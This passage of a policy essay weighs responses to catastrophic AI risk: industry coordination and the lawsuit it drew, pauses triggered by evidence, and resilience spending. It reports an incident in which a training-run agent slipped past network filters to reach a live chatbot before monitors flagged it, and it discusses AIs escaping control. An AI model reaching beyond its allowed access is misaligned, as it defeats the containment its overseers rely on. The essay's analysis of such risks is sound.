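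Ronacher, a software developer, shares many of Amodei's concerns but opposes his plan. He thinks it would leave a powerful technology in the hands of very few American companies, with evaluators who have close ties to them. He prefers models that anyone can download, which he thinks would spread the benefits and make it harder for big companies to operate as they do now. Downloadable models would reduce the concentration of power, but nobody could recall them if they turned out to be dangerous.

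Amodei's own plan is easier to reverse because companies would continue to train models, only more slowly. It starts with giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to each company so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not its rivals did. A company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement if the danger proves small, but also if the arrangement becomes inconvenient. The next steps are common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

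The proposal for companies to coordinate led to a lawsuit within a week. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers to AI services sued the companies on 18 September, claiming that a joint slowdown would give customers less for their money. The evidence she describes is public statements. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them, and in July senior staff at several companies had acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Public agreement that everyone should slow down is weaker evidence of a deal than a secret contract would be.

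The plaintiffs don't object if each company slows down on its own, or if the companies ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. Amodei had suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for safety discussions, while Altman thought companies could start without one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

The suit would not necessarily block coordination permanently, because a court could dismiss it, and Congress could change the law even if the companies lost. But even an undecided case may discourage companies from talking to each other, which matters if the danger is close. The plaintiffs' worry about power is also reasonable, because companies that can agree on how fast to improve their products may be able to agree on other things that suit them. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* itself says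 competition helps prevent a concentration of power. A law that applied to every company would be harder to achieve than a private agreement, but voters could remove the people who set the limits.

### Commitments triggered by evidence

People who disagree about p(doom) may still agree about what evidence would change their minds. They could decide in advance what a company or government must do if that evidence appears. Sceptics who expect the evidence never to appear lose little by agreeing, and worried people get a response that is ready before an emergency. A law that takes effect when testers find a specified danger would also avoid two years of debate after the warning.

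OpenAI has used something like this in its Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds at which a model's abilities require stronger safeguards. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the Hugging Face break-in and to preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

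A more specific failure led to the next pause. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in the network's filters and reached a public chatbot. It should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company stopped the run and later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI had assumed in its safety case, the argument that the run was safe, that the model couldn't reach the live internet.

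OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, and ended it on 1 October. The pause was easy to reverse because it affected only internal work and could end once OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and then attacked its own system to look for other gaps. The company abandoned the affected run and planned a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI could justify these steps without estimating the probability of extinction.

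This was an unusually easy case for a triggered pause. The failure did little harm, the monitors detected it, and one company could respond without asking anyone else. That company also decided when it had done enough. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, say that the pause had "a real competitive cost". But *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that earlier in September OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing power. Pausing training may have freed some of the computing power it needed, so its willingness to stop for less than a week doesn't show that it would stop for a year.

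Choosing the right trigger is also hard. Sarma and colleagues note that AI has passed professional exams and quickly mastered tests that researchers expected to remain difficult for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They would have milestones prompt a review instead of an automatic response. Examples include AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. A review can account for unforeseen circumstances, but it also gives opponents another chance to delay action.

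A proposal that Altman and Brockman published on 30 November leaves many of these problems unresolved. Companies would agree on limits to AI's abilities relative to people's and show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Scores would be easy to compare, but two models with the same score could differ greatly in how dangerous they are. OpenAI would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is more directly related to the danger. OpenAI doesn't say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored the rules.

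The case for waiting is weaker if the government might not act on a warning. In the earlier example, which assumed it always would, waiting for a test that detected 90% of real dangers had an expected loss of 11.7 units, slightly less than the 12 units from restraint now. If the government acted only half the time, the expected loss from waiting would rise to 15.8 units. Companies also have a reason not to look for evidence that would force them to stop, and the ones that look hardest may lose business to the ones that don't. Outside evaluators with a right to test every company's models would reduce the advantage of not looking.

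A fair trigger must also allow people to relax restrictions. Lawfare quotes Amodei as saying that an honest search for evidence of danger "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". It also warns that many bills define AI in ways that may not fit future models. A government could require a restriction to expire unless new tests justified it, although a short expiry date would let a determined company wait for it to lapse.

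### Measures that help at any level of risk

Some protections are worth having whether the probability of catastrophe is 0.01% or 20%. Hospitals can keep backup systems in case of a cyberattack, and software companies can repair flaws faster. These measures help whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or an AI system that has escaped its developers' control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call this approach resilience, and it is their main answer to catastrophic risk in their Knight Institute essay. They expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly. If so, there will be time to adapt, and drastic measures against a superintelligence that never arrives could worsen ordinary problems such as inequality.

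Sarma and colleagues favour similar investments by governments, including in technical staff who can evaluate AI systems and track their progress. They add that some protections have to exist before anyone needs them. For example, if a government waited until AI had replaced large numbers of workers before it began to expand retraining and unemployment insurance, those workers would be unprotected for years.

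Suppose a resilience programme costs 0.1 units, prevents 0.1 units of damage from ordinary accidents, and removes a twentieth of the risk of catastrophe. The ordinary damage it prevents covers its cost even if the risk of catastrophe is zero, so sceptics and worried people can both support it. But if the risk is 2%, the programme is far too weak, because it lowers the expected loss only from 20 units to 19, while restraint lowers it to 12.

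Resilience also helps least against the disaster that worries people most, one that leaves no survivors to recover. It can help to stop a disaster that develops in stages, such as an epidemic or a series of cyberattacks, but it would do much less against an AI that could outwit everyone defending against it. Sarma and colleagues also warn that many preparations won't be ready if human-level AI arrives within the next few years, as some company leaders expect. Resilience costs a modest amount, mostly borne by taxpayers, but relying on it alone would harm everyone if the danger turned out to be large and close.

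A government can combine these responses. It could begin strengthening its defences while negotiating triggers with companies and other countries. The technical staff it hired for this work could test whether a model had crossed a threshold and tell a minister when the evidence no longer justified a restriction.
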